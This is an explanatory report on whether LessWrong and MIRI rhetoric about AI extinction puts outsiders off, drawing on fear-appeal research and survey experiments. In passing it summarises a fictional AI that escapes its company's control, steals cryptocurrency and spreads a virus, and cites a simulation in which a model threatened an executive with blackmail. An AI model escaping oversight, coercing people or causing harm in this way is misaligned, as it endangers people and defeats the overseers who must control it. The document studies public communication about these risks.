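# Does LessWrong's rhetoric about AI risk put outsiders off? The evidence and how to measure it

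## How LessWrong writers talk about AI risk, and the complaint against it

LessWrong is an online forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Its members were among the early proponents of the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. Its best-known writers still make that argument with high stated certainty, jargon specific to the community and, at times, open despair. Readers inside and outside the forum have complained for years that this style drives away the outsiders who most need to hear the warning, namely members of the public, AI researchers, policymakers and journalists who do not belong to the community. Defenders answer that bluntness persuades better than caution.

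### LessWrong, MIRI and the wider field

The forum grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality whose main writers from November 2006 were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts there were the seed material for the new site, and some of the first users came from his transhumanist mailing list. He hoped for a lasting culture that would keep finding and training AI safety researchers while he worked on AI safety himself. Visitors might not have guessed this from an older About page, which described a community for the study of human rationality, with material from mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and mentioned technology and humanity's long-term future only as further interests.

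Yudkowsky arranged his essays into "sequences", sets of posts to read in order, which gave regular readers shared terms and examples. He turned mainly to writing fan fiction around 2013, according to a history on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). A full-time team relaunched LessWrong in late 2017, and activity recovered. According to the same history, that team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and took on other projects.

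The rationalist community consists of the people and organisations around the forum, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares now heads. In its 2024 mission and strategy update, MIRI described itself as a place for people who share a loose set of intuitions about how hard it is to develop smarter-than-human AI safely. It also cited Soares's December 2020 verdict that the research push of 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI's leaders have since spoken to the public more directly and criticised AI companies more openly.

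The AI safety field is much larger than this circle. It includes university groups, teams inside AI companies, government institutes and other nonprofits, and many of these people write in the ordinary style of science or policy. *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters*, a Center for AI Safety page for readers of MIRI's recent book, lists that book beside the centre's own university-style textbook. The wider field shares part of the claim. In 2023, hundreds of prominent AI figures signed an open letter that warned of extinction. The larger difference is over how likely catastrophe is. A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI remarked in 2022 that most people who work full time on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, put the chance of catastrophe far lower than he does.

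### Three samples

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post saying that humanity should aim for "death with dignity", which the title presented as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that it was obvious by now that people would not solve alignment or even try very hard, so they should work to die with slightly more dignity than they otherwise would. He discussed the leading research programmes by name, saying that one researcher's schemes had no chance of working before the company DeepMind destroyed the world, and that another's might at best produce a speculative warning that managers would find reasons to ignore.

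Yudkowsky then measured dignity in log odds of human survival. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds almost exactly one bit, as does one that raises it from 1 to 2 per cent. Yudkowsky rounded the figures and wrote of doubling humanity's chances from 0% to 0%. Readers who know the convention see a dry joke that makes a serious point, that small gains are worth working for, but other readers may well think he is giving up.

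The post advised readers to keep working, without panic, lies or crimes. Yudkowsky told them not to run through the streets wailing of doom, because he thought that would link a true belief with people who cannot control their emotions. He also refused to calm anyone with false hope, because if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from their words. So he cared how believers looked to others but would not soften the message. The last question in the post was whether it was all an April Fool's joke. He answered "Why, of course!" and then effectively took the answer back. A commenter later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and that last answer were jokes.

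The second sample was written for a mass audience.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for both decision-makers and "regular people". They wrote that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence (a machine that outthinks people at nearly everything) with anything like present techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They said this was not hyperbole, but that the situation was not hopeless, because nobody has yet built such a machine.

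The first part of the book argues that an AI would end up wanting the wrong things, mainly by comparison with evolution. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans use contraception and join monasteries. The same idea is applied to Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users talking. In one version Mink cages people and forces them to chat; in another it kills them because it prefers artificial partners. The second part follows a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its company's control, steals cryptocurrency and releases a virus that gives each infected person an average of twelve cancers. People then give Sable the computing power it wants so that it can look for cures. The third part calls for a treaty against further AI progress, inspection of large clusters of AI chips and a ban on research that makes training cheaper. States that build anyway would face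 military strikes as a last resort, even if those states threatened nuclear war.

The computer security expert Bruce Schneier called Yudkowsky and Soares's book "sober" in an endorsement, and readers can follow its parables without knowing LessWrong. But its British publisher advertised it with the phrase "global suicide bomb", so anyone who saw only the advertisement met a harsher tone than readers of the opening argument did.

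Forum members routinely share their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. In 2023 a regular contributor told a newcomer that he put doom at 70 per cent and thought anyone below about 20 per cent very unreasonable. Another member objected that the two figures were close together. On the log-odds scale they are 3.2 bits apart, a little less than the distance from 90 to 99 per cent. Someone replied that this seemed to violate common sense, since 20 and 70 per cent call for very different responses to a risk. The contributor who gave 70 per cent also granted that an AI that took over might leave people alive, so a listener may not know which disaster even a precise p(doom) refers to.

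### Five parts of the rhetoric

"Rhetoric" covers several things in these samples, and an audience could react to any one of them.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | AI may cause human extinction | The title of the 2025 book |
| Stated certainty | How sure the speaker claims to be | "Will die" instead of "may die"; a p(doom) above 90 per cent |
| Emotional tone | Dread, grief, scorn, gallows humour | Dying "with dignity" |
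| Jargon and register | Private terms, length, mathematical habits of speech | Log odds as the unit of dignity |
| Force or violence | Violent imagery, or proposals that rest on armed force | The "suicide bomb" of the sales copy; strikes on data centres |

A writer can soften the tone and leave the argument nearly unchanged. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a guest commentary in an AI policy publication, makes the book's argument more calmly. It opens with the progress of AI systems from faltering reasoning to legal briefs and medical diagnosis, and only then gives the book's conclusion that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI.

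Some parts of the complaint conflict, though. In a debate among effective altruists about whether their ideas need to sound so weird, one participant observed that jargon often makes AI risk sound less strange. A listener who hears that a goal-directed system may pursue unwanted goals with catastrophic results can mistake this for a worry about biased software. The same listener understands the claim that an AI may deliberately kill all humans, and finds it bizarre. So if outsiders dislike a plain version more than a technical one, that doesn't show they like jargon, because they may be reacting to a claim that the jargon obscured.

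The speaker's identity is separate from all five parts. Listeners may react differently to the same sentence from a government scientist and from a MIRI employee, because they already have a picture of MIRI. A commenter on the 2022 post described a brother who had decided not to worry about AI at all. The brother saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist, and old stories about the forum had given him the impression of a cult. He was reacting to a reputation, and rewording a particular post would not have changed that. A message effect (a change in the audience that comes from what someone says and how) calls for better texts, while a messenger effect (a change that comes from who says it) calls for other speakers.

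### What the critics say

The complaint is most serious on the writers' own premises. If AI may soon kill everyone, preventing it requires legislators, engineers and voters who have never heard of LessWrong, and most of them will give the idea only a few minutes. If in that time they meet near-certainty they cannot check, words they do not know, and either despair or contempt for people who disagree, they will dismiss the speaker as a crank. They will then judge the next person who raises the subject the same way, however careful that person is. One commenter on the 2022 post made this argument, writing that a steady stream of people who leave annoyed or hostile makes the destruction of the world a little more likely, and yet the community dislikes even discussing the problem.

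Other insiders objected to the post's effect on people who already agreed with it. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise its log odds of survival. He still found the framing "demotivating and depressing" and doubted that it would help him improve those odds. Another commenter, who had worked in public relations, expected the post to harm some readers psychologically and to make dealings with people outside the community harder. A newcomer reported that the post was the first result when he searched for the forum's views on AI risk, and guessed that most people who arrived by a link would read only the title or the summary. Those readers would miss the advice against panic and lying, which comes well below the opening announcement of defeat.

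The fullest account by an outsider was written in 2023 by a man who forecasts financial asset prices for a living. He had no background in machine learning and started taking AI risk seriously after seeing what GPT-3 and GPT-4 could do. He read several of Yudkowsky's main texts on the danger and found them "immensely opaque", with far more needless jargon than his own industry uses. One long list of reasons for doom struck him as a rant. He could not see how anyone reached 90 per cent confidence about systems that nobody understands, and thought that "50 or 60%" with an admission of unknowns would be more believable and still alarming. He also thought it looked bad for Yudkowsky, who had written millions of words, to tell a critic curtly that his piece was "kinda long" and ask him to pick out his best point. He warned that such things lead reasonable people to go and read that rationalism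 is a cult.

This reader disagreed with much of the argument, doubting for example that a superintelligence could quickly master nanotechnology or manipulate human brains. Despite his annoyance, he still concluded that even a 5 per cent risk would make AI probably the largest extinction threat of the next five years. His testimony supports the charge that the style annoys intelligent readers, but only his guess about other people supports the stronger charge that annoyed readers stop listening.

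The replies to the forecaster show why the dispute is hard to settle. Several members thanked him, and one regretted that so many others had answered his technical objections when his subject was presentation. A site administrator said he could not accept asking people to claim more modest beliefs than they held, and the forecaster replied that he had not asked for that. Others defended jargon, saying it saves specialists time. One wrote that he could tell colleagues a result in seconds but needed more than a day to prepare it for anyone else.

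A stronger defence against requests to soften the claim itself is that a softer message can win more agreement but lead to less of the action its author wants. In the effective altruists' debate, one participant suggested opening with milder failures, such as a system that carries out an instruction in a harmful way, and mentioning extinction later. The objection was that people who accept only the mild version will choose mild remedies. They might ask companies to keep a simple backup system ready, which helps when a recommendation algorithm goes wrong but would do little against an AI that could kill everyone.

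Other accounts suggest that the rhetoric won people over. One reader said the 2022 post had finally convinced him to try to solve alignment, because he now saw that the experts had no plan, and another said he had reoriented his life after the same experience. A third doubted that Yudkowsky was bad at public relations, since far fewer people would believe in the problem without him. In 2023 the contributor with the 70 per cent estimate said he had lowered it from 85 partly because the public and elites had received Yudkowsky's podcast interviews better than he expected, even though he thought Yudkowsky had handled them incompetently.

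Some critics object to the movement's strategy rather than its tone. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) charged that activists who want to slow AI have only sped it up so far and are on course to do so again. That would be a grave failure even if everyone liked how they write. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Landau-Taylor had long moved in the extended rationalist community, so he is not simply an outsider.

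These accounts show that the rhetoric has put some people off and moved others to act, but not how common either reaction is. The people who gave them were not sampled from a known population, and most of them wrote on the forums whose style was in dispute.

### Truth, belief and the cost of manner

People in these arguments tend to confuse three questions: whether the claim is true, whether people believe it, and whether the way it is made loses support. Whether a speaker is likable doesn't settle whether they are right about the danger, because an audience's feelings about a text are not evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

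Disbelieving a claim is easy to confuse with disliking how it is expressed. A person who reads that everyone will die and answers "I doubt it" may find the argument weak, and would find it just as weak in gentler words. John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first head of the US Defense Department's joint AI centre, wrote in an endorsement on Yudkowsky and Soares's website that he was sceptical that AI's present course would lead to extinction. He allowed that this might be a failure of his own imagination and said the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Publishers choose their endorsements, so he should not be taken as a typical reader, but he shows that someone can doubt the prediction and still take the proposals seriously. Ladish, by contrast, could work from the bleak premise but disliked the framing.

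The complaint is about receptivity, meaning how willing a person is to hear an argument out, believe it and act on it. Researchers can measure attention, belief, support for a policy or behaviour, and these need not change together. A frightening text might hold readers' attention but lower their trust in its author. A loss on any of these measures counts as an effect of the rhetoric only if the same people would have responded better to a different presentation of the same claim.

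### How researchers can tell the difference

Researchers can't observe the same person reading two versions of a text for the first time, so a survey experiment compares groups instead. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in politics, age, temperament and anything else that might affect their answers, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the texts.

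One of the groups is usually a control group, which reads nothing or something neutral. Comparing a LessWrong-style warning with a neutral text measures the combined effect of the warning's claim and style. To measure the effect of the style alone, researchers need a second warning that makes the same claim in different words.

Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often report effect sizes in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose support for regulation averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 20, and 54 in a group that reads a warning. The effect is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the warning supports regulation more strongly than about 58 per cent of the control group, compared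 with 50 per cent if the warning had no effect. Many social scientists call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, though a small shift across a whole electorate can still matter.

Random assignment also deals with self-selection, the distortion that arises when people choose whether to be in the group under study. Everyone who commented on the 2022 post had chosen to visit LessWrong, read at least some of the post and write a reply. People who closed the page after reading the title left no comment, and neither did people who felt mildly persuaded and moved on. The forecaster of 2023 had read several long texts before he complained of their length, and few casual readers would read that much. A survey of LessWrong's members would have the same problem, because it would miss the people whom the forum's manner had driven away.

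## Why an alarming warning might repel people or persuade them

Psychologists have long debated whether frightening messages work, studying campaigns about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. Their theories describe several ways in which a sentence like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" could fail to persuade a reader. Nate Soares of MIRI has a rival theory that cautious speakers are the ones who fail to persuade people.

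### Fear without a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat to them. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model, which became one of the most widely used accounts of how people respond to such messages. In this model, readers first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If they find it trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If they take it seriously, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out themselves (self-efficacy).

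People frightened by a warning try to control the danger if they see a workable remedy, for instance by booking a vaccination. Otherwise, they try to control their fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026), which summarises the current form of the model, lists avoidance, playing down the threat and rejecting the message among the ways they do this.

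The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes the worst possible outcome and includes the reader in it. It only implies a remedy, which is that nobody should build superintelligence. Almost no reader is building one, so the title alone gives them nothing to do. The model predicts that people who see only the title and believe it will tend to turn away, and that they would respond better if the text also gave them an action to take. It can't explain why a reader would laugh at the title, because a person has to accept a threat before fearing it.

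### Pressure, death and distance

Reactance is resisting a message because it feels like pressure or manipulation. Listeners feel that someone is trying to take a choice away from them, get irritated, and reclaim the choice by arguing against the message or thinking less of the speaker. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that Janis and Feshbach described something similar in 1953. Some of the people they made anxious stopped paying attention or avoided the subject, but others became aggressive towards the communicator. Later researchers connected reactance with fear. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a randomised trial about excessive drinking, treats reactance as the way people control their fear.

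Reactance theory predicts that an AI warning will provoke more anger and counter-argument if it tells people what to conclude than if it presents the same claim as the speaker's own view. It also suggests that reactions will vary by audience. For example, "Nobody may build this" should provoke more resistance from AI engineers than from schoolteachers, because the engineers would have to give up their careers.

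According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die first push the thought away, often by finding fault with whatever reminded them. Later they protect their self-esteem and hold more tightly to their existing view of the world. Readers of "everyone dies" should therefore dismiss the claim immediately, and more readily than a warning that people will lose control of AI, which doesn't mention death. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to argue that most of the public will reject the book's title.

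They also argue that the danger is too abstract. People remember information better when they can connect it to their own lives (the self-reference effect), and nobody has experienced swarms of nanomachines taking people apart. A warning about the reader's job or child, or an extinction story with familiar details, should hold attention better. The book's story about Sable partly answers this objection because its virus kills by causing cancer, which many readers have seen in their own families.

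### Who is speaking

A listener who can't check a claim may judge the person making it instead. According to source credibility theory, people give more weight to speakers they think are knowledgeable and honest, and less to those with something to gain. The same text should therefore persuade more people under the name of a respected scientist or public body than under the name of someone the audience regards as a crank, a difference known as the messenger effect.

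Credibility theory is less clear about the effect of stated certainty. A speaker who gives a 95 per cent chance of doom may sound like an expert with a firm result or like a fanatic. Listeners probably decide partly on what they already think of the speaker, so it is hard to separate the effect of the stated probability from that of the speaker's reputation.

### The case for plain conviction

Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues, by contrast, for bluntness, because people are very good at noticing how speakers feel about what they are saying. Listeners treat a belief in extinction as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. Soares also thinks people notice when a proposal doesn't match the danger behind it, so someone who believes that everyone may die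 but asks only for paperwork seems to be hiding something.

He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might kill everyone in a process that could start within three years.

Most of Soares's evidence comes from requests for endorsements of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one (Shanahan) gave his qualified statement, and another said they had no time. People the two could reach through a distant personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well. He also reports that few of the celebrities he emailed cold replied, and that most elected officials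 and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

The replies show that some prominent people with no stake in MIRI will publicly endorse a blunt warning, but not that the bluntness persuaded them, because Soares had no cautious version of the book to send to a similar group for comparison. The endorsers had also agreed to look at a whole book, whereas most outsiders will see a headline or a short clip.

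His other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. They took a milder approach, the legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares pointed instead to Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, who had criticized AI regulation as benefiting China or established companies. He inferred that politicians had never understood the bill as a response to a threat of extinction. He admits that he and his friend each found support for what they already thought, so the episode could not settle the question. The friend later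 said that the book's endorsements had slightly shaken their view of what politicians would accept, but added that success in 2025 would not prove that the same approach would have worked in 2023.

One commenter thought a stricter bill would have been less likely to pass because opponents could have attacked it more easily. He asked who would have switched to supporting it, given that AI companies and investors were lobbying against it. Soares replied that, as he remembered it, he too had expected a blunter bill to do worse in the vote but to improve the public conversation, though he admitted this might be hindsight. So they disagreed mainly about whether the vote was the right measure.

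The same commenter attributed the recent change of mood in Washington almost entirely to AI systems becoming more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023, and that people who spoke bluntly had helped bring about the change. Both explanations fit, because the systems improved and the warnings grew louder over the same period.

The commenter also objected to speaking as if contested claims were obvious. He wrote that listeners will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and will feel less free to ask why they should believe the claims. Soares largely agreed. In his footnotes, he explains that by courage he means naming the real problem in plain language, which a person can do politely, and that apparent arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because reactance theorists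 worry mainly about the manner of a warning, while Soares is defending its content. Another reader noticed that Soares's examples of courageous speech mostly begin with "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", while his examples of cowardice include phrases like "we can all agree". A first-person statement leaves the listener free to disagree, so a reactance theorist could recommend it too.

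Not every speaker can honestly speak with conviction, however. A commenter who put the risk nearer 25 per cent said he couldn't honestly announce that AI development should simply stop, because in many possible futures a badly designed halt would make things worse. Others warned that when a speaker argues that the chance is tiny but the stakes are enormous, listeners may suspect a familiar trick and stop paying attention. Soares also rejects that argument, and thinks people who believe the danger is substantial do damage by using it.

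### What frightening health messages achieve

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals at the time. It pooled results from 248 samples in 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The meta-analysis combined each sample's measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one figure.

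On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended, between the usual benchmarks for a small and a medium effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.22 to 0.35.

Roughly as Witte expected, messages worked better when they assured people that the recommended action was effective or that they could manage it. Those messages had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages without such assurance. The effect without assurance was still positive, so the stronger prediction, that fear without a remedy makes matters worse, did not hold on average. Individual experiments varied a great deal. In one that Wong and Cappella published in 2009, with more than 270 people in each comparison, the frightening message had an effect of −0.01 without an assurance and 0.81 with one.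 In a much smaller experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, the assurance made almost no difference.

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that they had found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. But their conclusion rests on averages over groups of studies, so particular audiences could still react badly. They also compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, which is closer to the choice between "everyone will die" and "AI could be catastrophic". Only 21 samples allowed this comparison, and the extra fear made a difference of −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. The researchers suggested that beyond some level, more fear neither helps nor harms, but the interval is wide enough that a real backfire is also possible.

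The researchers derived three predictions from terror management theory about messages that mention death, and found support for none of them. The one hint in the theory's favour is that, when the outcome was measured on the same day, messages that mentioned death had a smaller average effect (0.16) than other messages (0.34), with confidence intervals that barely overlap. But the messages about death still had a positive effect on average, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that most people simply reject them.

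Tannenbaum and colleagues also could not test the effect of source credibility across the literature, because most studies described the source too vaguely. A few experiments in their data did vary it. In one of these, Fukada's 1975 experiment on syphilis tests, a frightening message from a source with low credibility, with little assurance about the remedy, had an effect of −0.19. The effect rose to 0.58 with a credible source alone, 0.31 with better assurance alone, and 0.89 with both. Each figure rests on only 76 people, and two later experiments gave conflicting results on whether credibility helped at all.

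Health researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work overall. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute in which opponents say that fear provokes defensive reactions and works only in rare cases. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* agrees with the opponents, citing a review by Ruiter and colleagues in which messages that built confidence in the remedy changed behaviour more than threatening ones did. The two sides are closer on practical advice. Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the 2015 meta-analysis, recommended against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015).

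Newer work suggests that fear changes attitudes more easily than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found larger effects on attention and attitudes than on intentions. The only study that measured behaviour compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

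### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more than tetanus does, because it threatens whole societies and no individual can stop it. *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) proposed that dire warnings about climate change clash with many people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. People can protect that belief by deciding the warning is exaggerated, which gives them less reason to act.

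Two experiments supported this account. In one, participants read messages about global warming with either a doomsday ending or a hopeful one. Those who read the doomsday version became more sceptical, as Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* reports, and the shift was largest among people who believed strongly in a just world. But the hopeful version also offered a remedy, technology that could cut emissions, so Witte's model could explain the result without any reference to justice. The other experiment tested whether strengthening people's belief in a just world would make them more sceptical. With only 45 volunteers, recruited through Craigslist and split into two groups, an effect would normally have to be about 0.6 standard deviations or more to reach statistical significance, so the study could have missed a modest effect or exaggerated one.

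Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, and one of the interventions was designed to provoke negative emotions. The study was not a replication of the earlier experiments, but it shows what can happen when researchers measure several outcomes at once.

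| Outcome | Intervention that raised it most | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Planting trees through a tedious online task | None | None; several interventions reduced it |

Which approach to recommend depends on the outcome measured, since the results favoured alarm for sharing but no approach for tree planting. Making the problem feel closer increased belief slightly, which fits the abstractness theory. The benefits went largely to people who were not climate sceptics, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to convert doubters with a single text.

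Some of the measures took more effort than others. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a companion analysis, explains that participants rated four statements for belief and nine policies for support, each on a scale from 0 to 100. To have trees planted, they had to volunteer for a dull task that involved screening numbers. A later analysis of the same project, *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (2026), looked at three interventions that told people what others were doing. None of them raised belief, two raised willingness to share, and one reduced tree planting. People may forward a message because it moves them or because forwarding it is easy, and still do no more about the problem.

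### How far the comparison with AI holds

People know what cancer and car crashes are, and about 85 per cent of people worldwide believe that climate change is happening, according to *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025). A writer on those subjects mainly has to make an accepted danger feel urgent, whereas a writer on AI extinction first has to persuade readers that it could happen at all. Someone who finds the idea absurd won't be afraid of it, so the warning may never trigger the defences against fear that these theories describe. In a survey, this reader could look much like one who believed the warning but avoided thinking about it, since both would report little concern.

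Extinction by AI also has no precedent. The 1983 film *The Day After* affected public opinion about a nuclear war that had never happened, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that its audience knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions of people then alive remembered bombed cities. This distinction is reasonable, but it is an argument about one film, not a measurement. It also implies that warnings about extinction could become more persuasive if AI systems caused serious, visible harm.

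The biggest difference between warnings about AI and most of the experiments in the 2015 meta-analysis is the remedy. Most of those experiments were about health, where people can usually act for themselves, for example by getting vaccinated or stopping smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty, which readers can't bring about on their own. A treaty might be enough to meet the danger, but it looks out of reach. A duty to file annual reports, as in SB 1047, is easier to imagine but may seem useless against extinction. Witte's model would count both problems as weaknesses, and it gives some support to Soares's suspicion that a mild remedy undermines a grave warning.

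A reader could still write to a legislator, join a campaign or vote. A newcomer who commented on Soares's post thought a sense of incapability spoiled how well-informed people talk about AI risk. In the meta-analysis, fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people do once (0.43) than something they must keep doing (0.21), which might favour asking for a single letter over asking for years of activism. But people have much less reason to believe that one letter will produce a treaty than that one vaccination will protect them.

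Finally, these experiments test only part of what critics dislike about LessWrong. They compare more frightening content with less frightening content, but not a 95 per cent estimate of doom with a 30 per cent one, log odds with ordinary English, or despair with composure. The results make it less likely that fear alone drives most people away, and the other complaints remain largely untested. Each theory below would need its own comparison.

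| Theory | Prediction for an AI extinction warning | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extended parallel process model | Readers who believe the warning avoid the subject unless they see a remedy that works and that they can help to bring about | Adding such a remedy makes no difference to what they do |
| Reactance | Wording that dictates the conclusion causes more anger and counter-argument than the same claim in the first person | Both wordings cause equal anger and win equal agreement |
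| Terror management | Readers dismiss a warning that mentions death more quickly than one about loss of control | Readers accept both equally, even straight after reading |
| Source credibility | The same text persuades more people when it comes from a speaker they trust | Changing the speaker's name changes nothing |
| Abstractness | Familiar, personal detail holds readers better than the fate of the species | Readers remember and act on the abstract version just as much |
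| Soares's case for courage | A speaker who states the danger plainly convinces more people than one who shares the belief but hedges | Hedged speech wins at least as much belief and as much support for strong measures |

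## Randomised experiments with alarming texts about AI

Researchers have run few experiments with warnings about AI itself, most of them in 2024 or later. They gave people headlines, mock news articles or excerpts from reports, then asked for their views. None of the experiments used prose by LessWrong's best-known writers or set out to test how readers respond to Yudkowsky, Soares or MIRI as speakers. The results therefore show more about how people react to the claim that AI could be catastrophic than about how they react to the way the forum makes it.

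### Whether a warning raises concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments from February to June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain). They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes selective reporting harder. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

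The catastrophe headlines made readers more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rise was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the rise was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold, three or four of 69 tests would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

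A quarter of a point is a modest effect, about 6 per cent of the five-point scale's range, but these readers had seen only five headlines. The question was also ambiguous, because participants rated how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" a problem. A higher rating could mean that people expected a catastrophe, or only that they could now imagine one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

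A smaller experiment gives a better idea of whose views changed. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI. She modelled some of her questions on a 2023 poll, so the work dates from that year or later. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either in the hands of bad actors or by getting out of control. The fear version covered only these risks. The hope version also highlighted promising work on reducing them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

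The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Respondents rated existential risk from AI on a scale of 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Readers of the fear article were a third as likely as the control group to answer 1, and 9 per cent of them answered 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

These extremes matter for the complaint about LessWrong because a frightening article could convince some people and annoy others into rejecting the whole idea. Both ends of the scale would then fill up, while the average might barely move. In Roniger's sample, fewer people were at the sceptical end after reading. But the rise at the top amounts to only about 20 people, with about 300 in each group.

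*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer text. The study was mainly about wording, but the researchers also wanted to know whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. They gave 97 of their 815 American participants a packet called "Doomsday", with seven or eight pages of excerpts from a Center for AI Safety report on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and research by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude threatened an executive with blackmail during a simulation. The other participants read neutral descriptions of language models or of recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Everyone answered questions before and after reading.

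| Question group | Doomsday, before | Doomsday, after | Change | Change in the four neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher = more positive) | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Loss of human control to AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| AI replacing human workers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.01 to +0.02 |
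| Blame for harms: rank of the AI system (1 = most responsible) | 2.24 | 2.17 | −0.07 | −0.03 to +0.07 |

The Doomsday readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the answers are if opinions changed than if they did not. Researchers usually call evidence strong when the factor is above 10. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The evidence favoured no change in opinions about the replacement of workers or about how much blame users and developers deserve.

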